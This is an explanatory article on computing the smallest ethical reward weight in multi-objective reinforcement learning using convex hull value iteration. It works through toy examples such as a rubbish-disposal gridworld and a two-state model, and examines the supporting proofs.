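# Computing the smallest ethical weight with convex hull value iteration

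## An agent's own goal, an ethical reward and the weight between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards written by its designer. A well-trained agent does whatever brings the largest total reward over time. Researchers who also want the agent to behave ethically often write a second reward, which penalises harmful acts and rewards good ones. They multiply this ethical reward by a weight and add it to the first. If the weight is too small, the agent gets the most reward by accepting the penalty and carrying on with its task.

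The ethical embedding procedure computes a weight that is large enough and, in its fuller form, the smallest such weight. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar presented it at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2021, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*. They gave a longer account that year in a workshop paper, *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The procedure is based on an older algorithm, convex hull value iteration, which finds the policies that are best for at least one weighting of the rewards.

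### Rubbish on the path

*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with the Public Civility Game, in which two agents cross a grid from home to work. Rubbish on the ground blocks the agent on the left. It can throw the rubbish aside, which hurts the other agent if that agent is standing where the rubbish lands, or it can take the rubbish to a bin, which takes longer but harms nobody. The agent on the right does not learn. It walks forward to its own destination, except that half the time it stands still at the start.

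A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard way to model such a situation. It consists of a set of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. In the rubbish game, a state is the positions of both agents and the rubbish, and the actions are moves and pushes. The outcomes are probabilistic because the neighbour may hesitate, so the same push may hit it on one run and miss it on the next. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. Two policies, roughly described, are "throw the rubbish to the right and keep walking" and "push it to the bin, then walk".

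To compare policies one needs a number for each. The usual choice is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ]

Here s is the starting state, E is the average over chance events, and the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward that comes two steps late keeps 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of its value. So the trip to the bin lowers the value of the agent's journey even though the agent still arrives.

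If the agent is rewarded only for arriving (the individual reward R_0), its best policy is to throw the rubbish at the neighbour. Adding an ethical reward R_e for civil conduct turns the model into a multi-objective MDP (MOMDP). The states, actions and probabilities stay the same, but each step now yields two rewards, and each policy has a value vector (V_0, V_e) that holds the expected discounted sum of each. The figures below are invented, and small enough to check by hand.

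| Policy | V_0 | V_e | V_0 + 0.1·V_e | V_0 + 0.5·V_e | V_0 + 2·V_e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the neighbour | 10 | −4 | 9.6 | 8 | 2 |
| Wait, then throw it where nobody stands | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Take it to the bin | 7 | 2 | 7.2 | 8 | 11 |

The two value columns alone don't determine which policy is best. The throw has the highest V_0 and the lowest V_e, while the bin has the lowest V_0 and the highest V_e. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that value vectors in an MOMDP generally give only a partial order, so nobody can say which policy is optimal without further information about the priority of the objectives.

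### One number out of two

Linear scalarisation supplies that information in the simplest form, a weighted sum R_0 + w·R_e, where w is the ethical weight. The factor on the individual reward can stay at 1 because multiplying both factors by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies. The last three columns of the table show the effect of w. The agent's best policy is to hit the neighbour when w is 0.1, to wait and throw when it is 0.5, and to use the bin when it is 2.

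One could apply the weight to the finished value vector, or to each pair of rewards as it arrives. For a weighted sum the result is the same:

V_0 + w·V_e = E[ (R_0 + w·R_e at step 1) + γ·(R_0 + w·R_e at step 2) + … ]

The right-hand side is the value of a policy in an ordinary MDP with a single reward, so any standard algorithm works without modification. Q-learning, for example, keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state and needs one reward per step to update it.

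When objectives are combined non-linearly, the score of the total reward can differ from the sum of the scores for each step. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a function that scores a value vector by its distance from a target of (3, 3). An agent receives rewards of (0, 3) and (3, 0) over two steps. Without discounting, the total is (3, 3), which scores 0, but scoring each step separately and adding the results gives −3.03. A learner that adds up the scores for each step would therefore maximise the wrong quantity.

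But a weighted sum cannot make every policy optimal. The same survey describes a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a third site with some of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two sets of clients. If that site holds too little of each mineral, though, no choice of weights makes it the best. A designer who commits to a weighted sum therefore has to know that some choice of weights makes the desired policy optimal.

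### Ethical policies and the embedding problem

The ethical reward has two parts. The normative part, R_N, is zero or negative and penalises breaking a norm, such as the norm against hitting the neighbour. The evaluative part, R_E, is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy acts, such as using the bin. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues take this division from moral philosophy, particularly the twentieth-century debate on supererogatory acts, which are good but not obligatory. A list of duties and prohibitions leaves out such acts, while a scale of praise alone would let an agent pile up good deeds and still ignore some of its norms. Throwing the rubbish where nobody is standing breaks no norm and earns no praise, so it scores zero on both parts. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues treat the two parts as equally important and add them to get R_e = R_N + R_E.

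An ethical policy is one that reaches the best attainable value on both the normative part and the evaluative part. In the table, only the bin policy qualifies. The agent that waits and throws obeys every norm, but its policy counts as unethical because it doesn't earn all the praise it could. This strict definition fits awkwardly with the philosophy behind it, because it makes acts beyond the call of duty compulsory for the agent when they are optional for people. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues concede that the definition may seem too restrictive, but defend it as necessary for giving any guarantee at all.

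It also assumes that a single policy can achieve both the best normative value and the best evaluative value. If the agent could reach the bin only by stepping on the neighbour's feet, no policy would achieve both, and so no policy would be ethical. The paper rules this case out by assumption, citing the maxim that ought implies can. Under this assumption, any policy that maximises the total of R_N + R_E must also maximise each part, so a policy cannot reach the highest total by breaking a norm to earn more praise.

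There can be many ethical policies. An agent that bins the rubbish and then wanders about before going to work has behaved as ethically as one that hurries. The designer would prefer the agent that hurries, and the definition of an ethical-optimal policy selects it by requiring the highest individual value V_0 among the ethical policies. Several policies may meet this definition, but they all have the same value vector.

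With the individual weight fixed at 1, the ethical embedding problem is to find a w > 0 such that every policy that is optimal for the single reward R_0 + w·R_e is ethical-optimal in the original MOMDP. The condition covers every optimal policy because a learner could settle on any of them. In the table, waiting and throwing scores 9 at w = 1, the same as using the bin, so w must be greater than 1.

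Usually the weights are set first and the policy is chosen to suit them. In one scenario that Roijers and colleagues discuss, a transport planner waits for the day's price of pollution credits, which fixes the weights, and then selects the best policy at that price. Here, by contrast, the designer already knows which policy is wanted and has to find a weight that leads to it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove in the conference paper that such a weight exists whenever an ethical policy does, so the designer does not face the mining owner's problem.

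### Weights set by hand

The idea of steering an agent with an extra ethical reward is older than the procedure. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues divide the work into reward specification, which turns ethical knowledge into a reward, and ethical embedding, which puts that reward into the environment where the agent learns. Their 2021 contribution is to the embedding, and they take the rewards as given.

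Wu and Lin (2017) describe an earlier way to embed ethics in an agent's reward in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They assume that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever goal the person is pursuing, and compare the agent's policy with one derived from records of human actions. Their method adds a penalty to the task reward when the agent leans towards an action that people hardly ever take, and a bonus when it neglects an action that people strongly favour. Two scale factors, c_n for penalties and c_p for bonuses, set the size of these additions relative to the task reward.

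In one of Wu and Lin's tests, "Grab a Milk", a robot crosses a room of ten by ten cells to fetch milk. There are 16 babies in the room, and five of them are crying. The task reward is 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for anything else, regardless of what happens to the babies. With the extra reward, the robot learned to avoid the quiet babies and comfort crying ones, and it comforted more of them than did the simulated humans whose behaviour supplied the data. But the designer chooses c_n and c_p, and Wu and Lin report results for the values that performed best. They give no way to tell in advance whether a pair of values is high enough, and a different room might need a different pair. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues knew of no study with a linear weighting that gave a theoretical guarantee of ethical behaviour.

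The best-known objection to weighted sums in this setting comes from Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*. Under a linear sum, what the agent learns depends heavily on the relative scale of the rewards. In the invented table, a weight of 2 is enough to send the agent to the bin. If the designer expresses the task reward in pence instead of pounds, every V_0 becomes a hundred times larger. With the weight still at 2, hitting the neighbour then scores 1000 − 8 = 992 and the bin scores 700 + 4 = 704, so the agent's best policy is now the harmful one, although only the units have changed. This dependence on scale is tolerable where ethics is one consideration among several, but not where the ethical objective must be met in full, as with a robot that goes out to buy something and must never steal it.

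Vamplew and colleagues concluded that aligned agents need to do something other than maximise a single expected utility. They proposed keeping the utilities as a vector and selecting actions by a non-linear rule. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues accept the criticism but keep the weighted sum, because it lets an ordinary algorithm do the learning. They calculate the weight from the given rewards. If the designer multiplies the task reward by a hundred, the calculated weight also rises a hundredfold, and the agent still goes to the bin. Between their 2021 papers and their 2022 article, they made the ethical rewards in the civility game ten times smaller, and the weight they calculated was accordingly ten times larger.

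I think that disposes of the objection as far as units are concerned.

 It holds only as long as someone repeats the calculation whenever the rewards change.

### The smallest weight that works

In the invented table, any weight above 1 solves the embedding problem, so even a million would work. The conference paper requires only a weight that works. In the workshop paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues ask for the smallest such weight because they want to be "as little intrusive" as possible with the agent's learning. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues give much the same reason in 2022, saying that the new environment should stay as similar as possible to the original one, in which the agent had only its individual objective.

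The same ethical-optimal policies are optimal at every weight above the threshold, but the choice of weight changes the rewards the agent receives while learning. With a weight of a million, the reward for getting to work is tiny compared with the reward for using the bin. Neither paper compares training runs at different weights above the threshold, so they do not show whether a small weight also makes learning faster or more reliable.

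The procedure for finding the minimal ethical weight has three steps:

1. Compute the partial convex hull, that is, the value vectors that are best for at least one weighting of the form (1, w) with w above 0, using an adapted version of convex hull value iteration.
2. Pick out the vector with the highest ethical value, which belongs to the ethical-optimal policies, and the runner-up in ethical value.
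3. Solve for the weight above which the ethical-optimal vector has a higher weighted sum than the runner-up from every starting state, and set w slightly higher.

In the table, the runner-up policy is to wait and throw. The last step is to solve 7 + 2w > 9, which gives a threshold of 1, so a weight of 1.01 is enough.

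## How convex hull value iteration works

The first step of the procedure requires the value vector of every policy that is optimal for some ethical weight. Convex hull value iteration (CHVI) finds these vectors. Barrett and Narayanan (2008) published the algorithm thirteen years before the procedure, in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, which is about agents whose priorities change rather than ethics. An agent that has learned the best policy for one weighting of its rewards may need a different policy for another, and relearning takes time. CHVI finds the best policies for all weightings in a single calculation, so the agent can switch between them without relearning.

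### Four stashes of food

Barrett and Narayanan begin with a guinea pig running through a maze it knows well. The maze has four stashes of food, each containing hay, carrot, or some of both. The experimenter takes the animal out once it has eaten, so it gets only one stash per run. Among the guinea pigs, Chester likes only hay, Milo likes only carrot, and Louis likes both equally.

| Location | (hay, carrot) | Chester, weights (1, 0) | Louis, weights (0.5, 0.5) | Milo, weights (0, 1) |
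|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

The two weights add up to 1 here, so location 3 is worth 0.6 to every animal. A guinea pig should head for location 1 if its weight on hay is above 0.6, for location 2 if its weight on hay is below 0.4, and for location 3 in between. If the weight on hay is instead fixed at 1, as the weight on the individual reward is in the ethical problem, the best policy switches from location 1 to location 3 at a carrot weight of 2/3, and from location 3 to location 2 at 3/2.

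Location 4 is never a guinea pig's best choice, whatever the weight on hay. It comes closest when that weight is 0.6, where it scores 0.58 and locations 1 and 3 each score 0.6. Yet no other stash has more of both foods, since location 4 has more carrot than location 1 and more hay than location 3.

Location 4 is worse than a mixture of locations 1 and 3. An animal that went to location 1 on a quarter of its runs and to location 3 on the rest would average 0.7 of hay and 0.45 of carrot, which is as much hay as location 4 and more carrot. So for any weights, the mixture scores at least as well as location 4. The mixture's score is an average of the scores for locations 1 and 3, so at least one of those locations scores as well as the mixture, and therefore at least as well as location 4.

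### What belongs to the hull

The vectors for locations 1, 2 and 3 make up the convex hull of the maze. In geometry, the convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all, like a rubber band stretched around pins. In multi-objective research, as Roijers and colleagues explain, the term covers only the part of the outline that is best for some weighting. If a guinea pig could refuse to eat, the vector (0, 0) would be a corner of the geometric shape, but only an animal that disliked both foods would choose it.

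The Pareto front is a larger set that contains every policy that no other policy beats on one reward while at least matching it on the rest, so it includes location 4. Painter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), who build a search method on CHVI in *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree-Search*, describe CHVI's pruning step as removing Pareto-dominated points. A program that only compares vectors in pairs would keep location 4. It would still find the right best score for each weighting, because a vector that isn't the best for any weighting doesn't affect the maximum, but it would have to carry more vectors through the calculation.

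When the weight on hay is exactly 0.6, locations 1 and 3 tie, and so does every random mixture of them. Each mixture is "best for some weighting", so a convex hull that allows randomised policies can contain infinitely many policies. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) therefore distinguishes the convex hull from a convex coverage set, which is a selection from the hull with at least one best policy for every weighting. The two terms are often used interchangeably. A coverage set is enough for computing an ethical weight.

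A finite list of vectors is enough to cover the infinitely many weightings. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) explains this geometrically. In an MOMDP with finitely many states and actions, the value vectors of randomised policies, averaged over the starting states, form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. Roijers and colleagues reach the same conclusion by considering policies. Fixing the weighting turns the MOMDP into an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal policy that takes one definite action in each state. There are only finitely many such policies, so the algorithm doesn't need to include randomised ones.

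### From one number to a set of vectors

CHVI extends value iteration, which Richard Bellman published in 1957. Value iteration works from a complete model, with all the transition probabilities and rewards. For each state s and action a it keeps one number, Q(s, a), which is an estimate of the value of taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. The estimates can start anywhere. The algorithm then goes through all the states and actions, over and over, and replaces each estimate with a better one:

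Q(s, a) ← E[ r(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that follows, and a′ is an action available there. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. After enough sweeps, the values converge.

With two rewards and no weight, there is no single best next action, so Barrett and Narayanan keep every candidate that could turn out to be best. In place of the number Q(s, a) they store a set of vectors, written H(s, a) here, and the update becomes:

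H(s, a) ← E[ r(s, a) + γ · hull( union over a′ of H(s′, a′) ) ]

The update uses four operations on sets, three of which are enough when an action has only one possible outcome. The algorithm first merges the sets for all the actions available in the next state, pooling their vectors and discarding those that aren't best under any weighting. It then scales the remaining vectors by γ, because the rewards arrive a step later, and translates them by adding the immediate reward vector to each.

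When the next state is random, the algorithm also has to add hulls. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with the hull {(6, 0), (4, 2)} or a state with the hull {(2, 0), (0, 4)}, with no discounting. Multiplying each hull by its probability of one half gives {(3, 0), (2, 1)} and {(1, 0), (0, 2)}. Because the agent can plan separately for each state, the algorithm adds every vector in one set to every vector in the other, which gives (4, 0), (3, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 3).

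The vector (3, 1) then drops out, since (3, 2) is better. It represents a plan that chooses the more ethical option in one state and the less ethical option in the other. With the factor on the individual reward fixed at 1, the more ethical option is worthwhile in the first of these states only if the ethical weight is at least 1. The less ethical option is worthwhile in the other only if the weight is at most 1/2, so no agent with a constant weight would make both choices.

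Barrett and Narayanan note that the same technique can be built into methods that learn from experience, such as temporal-difference learning, which adjusts its estimates after each step. The method has to be off-policy, meaning it can learn about policies other than the one the agent is following, because the agent learns several policies at once.

### Two states by hand

An invented model has two states, s0 and s1, and a discount factor γ of 0.5. Each vector gives the individual value first and the ethical value second. In s1, the agent has three actions, with rewards of (6, 0), (4, 2) and (4.5, 0.5), and each ends the episode. In s0, the agent can either end the episode immediately for a reward of (3, −3) or move to s1 for a reward of (−1, 0).

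The calculation starts in s1, where the value vectors are just the rewards because nothing comes afterwards. With an ethical weight of w, the three actions score 6, 4 + 2w and 4.5 + 0.5w. The third score exceeds 6 only when w is above 3, and exceeds 4 + 2w only when w is below 1/3. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the algorithm discards (4.5, 0.5), and the hull at s1 is {(6, 0), (4, 2)}.

The weight w is the most individual value the agent will give up for one unit of ethical value. In moving from (6, 0) to (4.5, 0.5), the agent gives up 1.5 of individual value and gains 0.5 of ethical value, a loss of 3 per unit gained. In moving from there to (4, 2), it gives up only 0.5 and gains 1.5, a loss of 1/3 per unit. An agent willing to make the first move will also make the second, so it never stops at (4.5, 0.5). Along a hull, however, the loss per unit rises with every step towards more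 ethical value.

For the action in s0 that leads to s1, scaling the hull at s1 by 0.5 gives {(3, 0), (2, 1)}, and translating the result by (−1, 0) gives {(2, 0), (1, 1)}. The other action in s0 adds (3, −3). All three vectors are best for some weight, so the hull at s0 is {(3, −3), (2, 0), (1, 1)}.

As points, with individual value along the bottom and ethical value up the side, the vectors look like this:

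```
V_e
  1 |       C
  0 |               B
 -1 |
 -2 |
 -3 |                       A
    +-------+-------+-------+--- V_0
    0       1       2       3
```

Policy A stops at once, B moves on and takes (6, 0), and C moves on and takes (4, 2). Going from A to B, the agent gives up 1 of individual value and gains 3 of ethical value, so the best policy changes from A to B at an ethical weight of 1/3. Going from B to C, it gives up 1 and gains 1, so the best policy changes again at a weight of 1.

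Each of these vectors can also be drawn as a line over w. The individual value is the line's height at w = 0, and the ethical value is its slope.

| Policy from s0 | Line | w = 0 | w = 1/3 | w = 1/2 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop at once | 3 − 3w | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | −3 |
| B: move on, take (6, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C: move on, take (4, 2) | 1 + w | 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

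The highest line is A's up to w = 1/3, B's from there to w = 1, and C's beyond that. The highest segments form a line that only bends upwards, and a vector is on the hull if its line touches this bent line, even at a single point. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues draw the hull both as points and as lines in their workshop paper. The points make it easy to find the vector with the most ethical value, and the lines show the weight at which that vector becomes the best.

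Running ordinary value iteration at a few weights and collecting the winners can miss a policy that is best only at weights in between. In this example, a designer who tried only w = 0.1 and w = 2 would find A and C but miss B. The lines for A and C cross at w = 1/2, so the designer might conclude that a weight of 0.51 is enough to make C the best policy. But at 0.51, B scores 2 and C only 1.51, so the agent takes B. Roijers and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many weights to cover, and that a scheme that guaranteed complete coverage by running a single-objective method finitely many times would in effect be a multi-objective method.

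Roijers and colleagues compare the bent line with the value function of an agent that can't fully observe its state. In 1980, White and Kim used this connection to solve multi-objective problems with existing algorithms for hidden states. They imagined that only one of the rewards was real and that the agent didn't know which, so a reward's weight became the probability that it was the real one. A guinea pig that thought there was a 70% chance that only hay was nourishing would choose the same stash as one with a weight of 0.7 on hay. This approach is inefficient because general algorithms for hidden states don't exploit the fact that the agent can see everything except which reward is real.

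### Why the sets come out right

Barrett and Narayanan prove the algorithm correct by fixing a weighting w and showing that the update for sets then becomes the ordinary update for numbers. Here the number being updated is Q_w(s, a), the highest weighted sum among the vectors in H(s, a).

The immediate reward is the same for every vector in the set, so it adds the same amount to each weighted sum and does not affect which is highest. The discount factor multiplies all the future sums by the same non-negative number and can't reverse their order. If chance decides the next state, each new vector is a sum with one part for every possible next state, and the agent can choose the parts independently. The highest total therefore comes from choosing the highest part for each state. Finally, taking the hull removes only vectors that are not needed to reach the maximum for any weighting, so the highest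 weighted sum in the merged set is the same as before the pruning. What remains is:

Q_w(s, a) ← E[ w · r(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q_w(s′, a′) ]

In this formula, w is the whole weight vector and w · r is the weighted sum of the rewards. The formula is Bellman's update for an MDP whose single reward is that weighted sum.

In the two-state model, convex hull value iteration and ordinary value iteration give the same value for s0 at an ethical weight of 2. Ordinary value iteration scores the actions in s1 at 6, 8 and 5.5 and keeps 8. Moving on from s0 then scores −1 + 0.5 × 8 = 3, and stopping scores −3, so the value of s0 is 3. In the hull at s0, the best vector at this weight is (1, 1), which also scores 1 + 2 × 1 = 3.

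The agreement holds after every sweep as well as at the end. Suppose a program starts with the single vector (0, 0) everywhere and updates s0 before s1. After one sweep, the entry for moving on from s0 is (−1, 0), because s1 still had its starting vector when the program updated s0. Ordinary value iteration at a weight of 2, updating in the same order, also gives an estimate of −1 for that move after one sweep. In the second sweep both calculations use the updated values of s1, and a third sweep changes nothing.

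Since the numbers match at every stage, the standard proof that value iteration converges also covers CHVI. Barrett and Narayanan conclude that, for every weighting, CHVI converges exactly as quickly as ordinary value iteration. This is true of the number of sweeps, but each sweep takes longer because the program has to handle sets. In a model where the agent can return to earlier states, the vectors usually approach their final values without reaching them. The program stops when the changes are small enough, which leaves a small error in the vectors.

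The proof depends on the score being a weighted sum. With a non-linear score, such as the distance from a target, the immediate reward would not cancel out of the comparison, and the algorithm might discard a vector that would later turn out to be the best.

### Keeping only weights of the form (1, w)

Barrett and Narayanan tested the algorithm on a problem with three rewards. An agent leaves its home base on a grid to fetch two kinds of resource, and it earns a reward for each one it brings back. Two cells contain enemies, and each time the agent enters one, it has a 10% chance of being attacked. If it is attacked, it receives a penalty, loses everything it is carrying and returns to the base. With γ at 0.9, there are six policies that are each best for some weighting of the rewards. One goes through both enemy cells to collect both resources, and another collects a single resource and avoids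 the enemies.

Policies that are best only when a resource has a negative weight are of no use for the task, so they were left out. More generally, anyone who knows something about the permissible weights can compute a partial convex hull, which contains only the vectors that are best for those weights. The pruning step then discards more vectors at every update, which reduces the computation.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use this option in the workshop paper. Restricting the weights to (1, w) with w above 0 rules out agents that seek to do harm, which would have a negative w, and agents that care only about ethics, which would have an individual weight of 0. With an individual weight of 0, wandering about after binning the rubbish would score the same as hurrying to work, and setting that weight to 1 breaks the tie.

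Neither of the 2021 papers spells out how to prune for these weights, but with two rewards it takes only a few lines of arithmetic:

1. Start with the vector that has the highest individual value. If several tie, take the one among them with the highest ethical value.
2. For every vector with more ethical value than the current one, divide the individual value lost by the ethical value gained.
3. Move to the vector with the lowest result, and keep it. If several tie, take the one with the most ethical value.
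4. Repeat from step 2 until no vector has more ethical value than the current one.

In s1, the search starts at (6, 0). Moving to (4, 2) loses 2/2 = 1 unit of the first value per unit of ethical value gained, while moving to (4.5, 0.5) loses 1.5/0.5 = 3. The search therefore skips (4.5, 0.5) and moves to (4, 2), where it ends because that vector has the most ethical value.

A program can apply this pruning at every update. The correctness proof considers one weighting at a time, and that weighting stays the same throughout the agent's run. A vector that is suboptimal at every permitted weight in s1 therefore cannot become part of an optimal policy in s0. If the program had kept (4.5, 0.5), scaling and translating it would have given (1.25, 0.25) at s0. This vector scores 1.5 at w = 1, while B and C both score 2, and it is also suboptimal at every other positive weight.

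In the conference paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues keep the normative and evaluative rewards separate, so each value vector has three numbers and the weights have the form (1, w, w). Restricting the weights removes much more here, because the full hull would also contain policies that are best only when, for example, praise counts for far more than norms, or the reverse. Using the same weight for both rewards leaves only one unknown, w. The workshop paper adds the two ethical rewards beforehand, which gives the same weighted sums from vectors of only two numbers.

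The completed hull can also be used to find the weights for which a given policy is optimal. Barrett and Narayanan suggest doing this to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour. If an agent acts optimally and moves from s0 to s1, its ethical weight must be at least 1/3. If it then takes (4, 2), the weight must be at least 1. The designer of an ethical environment can use the same reasoning before the agent exists. To ensure that the agent will move to s1 and take (4, 2), the designer has to set w above 1.

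## What the proofs establish about the smallest weight

In the conference paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that, like the two-state model, every MOMDP with finitely many states and actions has a sufficient ethical weight if at least one policy is ethical. In the workshop paper, they add a theorem that reduces the search for the smallest weight to comparing two value vectors.

### Why a large enough weight exists

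Let the ethical-optimal policy have the value vector (V_0\*, V_e\*) and let some unethical policy have the vector (V_0, V_e). In at least one state the unethical policy has less ethical value, since otherwise it would count as ethical. From that state, the ethical-optimal policy has the higher weighted sum when V_0\* + w·V_e\* > V_0 + w·V_e, which rearranges to:

w > (V_0 − V_0\*) / (V_e\* − V_e)

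The right-hand side is the individual value the agent gains by misbehaving, divided by the ethical value it loses. Once w exceeds this fraction, the unethical policy is no longer optimal, and raising w further increases the ethical policy's advantage. If the unethical policy also has less individual value, the fraction is negative and any positive weight is enough.

In the invented table for the rubbish game, the bin policy has the vector (7, 2). Throwing the rubbish at the neighbour has the vector (10, −4), which gives a fraction of 3/6 = 0.5. Waiting and then throwing has the vector (9, 0), which gives 2/2 = 1, so a weight above 1 exceeds both fractions.

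The same argument works for a larger model, because a finite list of fractions always has a largest member. The list is finite because a deterministic policy chooses one action for each state. With four actions and ten states there are 4¹⁰ such policies, or about a million, but we can know that a sufficient weight exists without searching through them. When the weight w is above the largest fraction, every optimal policy is ethical. All ethical policies have the same ethical value, so w times that value adds the same amount to each, and the optimal policies are the ethical ones with the highest V_0, which are the ethical-optimal policies.

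The list doesn't include the infinitely many policies that randomise. They don't change the result, because a randomised policy is optimal only if it randomises among optimal actions, and above the threshold those actions all belong to ethical-optimal policies. For example, if the agent uses the bin on 99 runs out of 100 and waits and throws on the remaining run, its average values are (7.02, 1.98), and the fraction is again 0.02/0.02 = 1.

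The theorem needs the number of actions to be finite. Suppose a driver can exceed the speed limit by any amount x between 0 and 1, which gains √x of individual value and loses x of ethical value. The fraction is 1/√x, which grows without limit as x shrinks. So whatever the weight, the best policy is to speed by some amount, even though the driver could obey the limit exactly.

In their 2022 article, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove the existence result again with weights of the form (1 − w, w), where w lies between 0 and 1. They take an unethical policy with more individual value than the ethical-optimal one and subtract its weighted sum:

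f(w) = (1 − w)·(V_0\* − V_0) + w·(V_e\* − V_e)

The function f is negative at w = 0 and positive at w = 1. Since f is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, by Bolzano's theorem. It is also a straight line, so it stays positive after that point. The threshold is the largest of these zeros across the unethical policies.

Dividing both weights by 1 − w converts a weight of w on this scale to w/(1 − w) on the earlier one, where the individual weight is 1. For waiting and throwing, f(w) = −2(1 − w) + 2w = 4w − 2, which is zero at w = 0.5. This converts to 0.5/0.5 = 1, the threshold found above. A zero at 0.99 would correspond to a threshold of 99. Every zero lies below 1, so the designer never has to set w to 1, where the agent would ignore its own task.

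### Two vectors are enough

Computing a million fractions to find the largest would be slow, and the convex hull makes it unnecessary. By the theorem in the workshop paper, the designer needs only the ethical-optimal vector and the second-best vector, (V_0′, V_e′), which is the hull vector with the next highest ethical value. The threshold is the weight at which they tie:

w\* = (V_0′ − V_0\*) / (V_e\* − V_e′)

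Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue that if the ethical-optimal vector has a higher weighted sum than the second-best, then some hull vector other than the second-best has the highest weighted sum. They then argue that this vector must have more ethical value than the second-best, and that only the ethical-optimal vector does.

The proof doesn't show why the maximum must have more ethical value. A third vector could have less ethical value than the second-best but much more individual value, and the proof has to rule out that it is still ahead of both.

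It is ruled out because the switching weights, at which neighbouring hull vectors tie, rise with ethical value. Let L, M and H be three neighbours on the hull, in order of increasing ethical value. Because M is on the hull, there is some weight m at which no vector scores higher than M. At m, M scores at least as high as L, so m is at or above the weight where L and M tie. M also scores at least as high as H there, so m is at or below the weight where M and H tie. The tie between L and M therefore cannot come at a higher weight than the tie between M and H.

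A weight above the last switching weight is therefore above all the earlier ones too. At such a weight, every hull vector scores higher than its neighbour with less ethical value, so the ethical-optimal vector scores highest of all. Just below the last switching weight, the second-best vector scores higher than the ethical-optimal one, so the threshold cannot be lower.

In the two-state model, the hull at s0 consists of the points A (3, −3), B (2, 0) and C (1, 1). The switching weights are 1/3, where B overtakes A, and 1, where C overtakes B. At a weight of 1.1, A, B and C score −0.3, 2 and 2.1.

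The argument works only if the second-best vector comes from the hull. The model has one more policy at s0, with the vector (1.25, 0.25), which the algorithm discards because no weight makes it best. This policy has the second-highest ethical value of all, and putting its vector into the formula gives (1.25 − 1)/(1 − 0.25) = 1/3. But at a weight of 0.34, C scores 1.34 and B still scores 2, so the agent takes B. A designer who ranked all the policies by ethical value without computing the hull would get a third of the weight needed.

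Sometimes the partial hull contains only one vector. The ethical-optimal policy then has the highest individual value as well, and every positive weight works.

### The tie at the threshold

At w\*, the ethical-optimal policy and the second-best policy have the same weighted sum, as waiting and using the bin do at a weight of 1 in the rubbish table. Weights of 1.01 and 1.001 both solve the embedding problem, but a weight of 1 does not, because the agent could choose either policy. So there is no smallest weight that works, and the "minimal ethical weight" is the lower limit of the weights that do.

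The designer therefore adds a small positive number, ε, to the threshold. In both 2021 papers, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use ε = 0.01 with a threshold of 0.7. In 2022 they use ε = 0.1 with a threshold of 7, which is the same margin relative to the threshold, about 1.4%.

If the values were exact, any ε above 0 would work. But value iteration leaves a small error in the values, which carries over into the threshold. If each of the four values behind the rubbish calculation could be off by 0.01, each difference could be off by 0.02, and the computed threshold could range from 1.98/2.02 to 2.02/1.98, or roughly 0.98 to 1.02. An ε of 0.01 would be too small to cover this error. In the papers, ε is chosen by hand rather than derived from the numerical error.

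A small ε also makes the weighted sums of the two policies nearly equal. The gap is ε·(V_e\* − V_e′), so at a weight of 1.01 the bin scores 9.02 and waiting scores 9. An agent has to estimate its action values quite accurately to tell the two policies apart.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) applies ε to the weighted sum instead, requiring the ethical policy to score at least ε more than every other policy on the hull. In the rubbish table with ε = 0.01, the condition is 7 + 2w ≥ 9.01, so w must be at least 1.005. The designer chooses the size of the gap directly, and that gap determines the extra weight.

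### Which states the guarantee covers

Both the value vector and the threshold depend on the state in which the agent starts. An agent that has already put the rubbish in the bin has no ethical choices left, so any weight works. An agent that starts in another state may have much to gain from acting unethically and therefore need a large weight.

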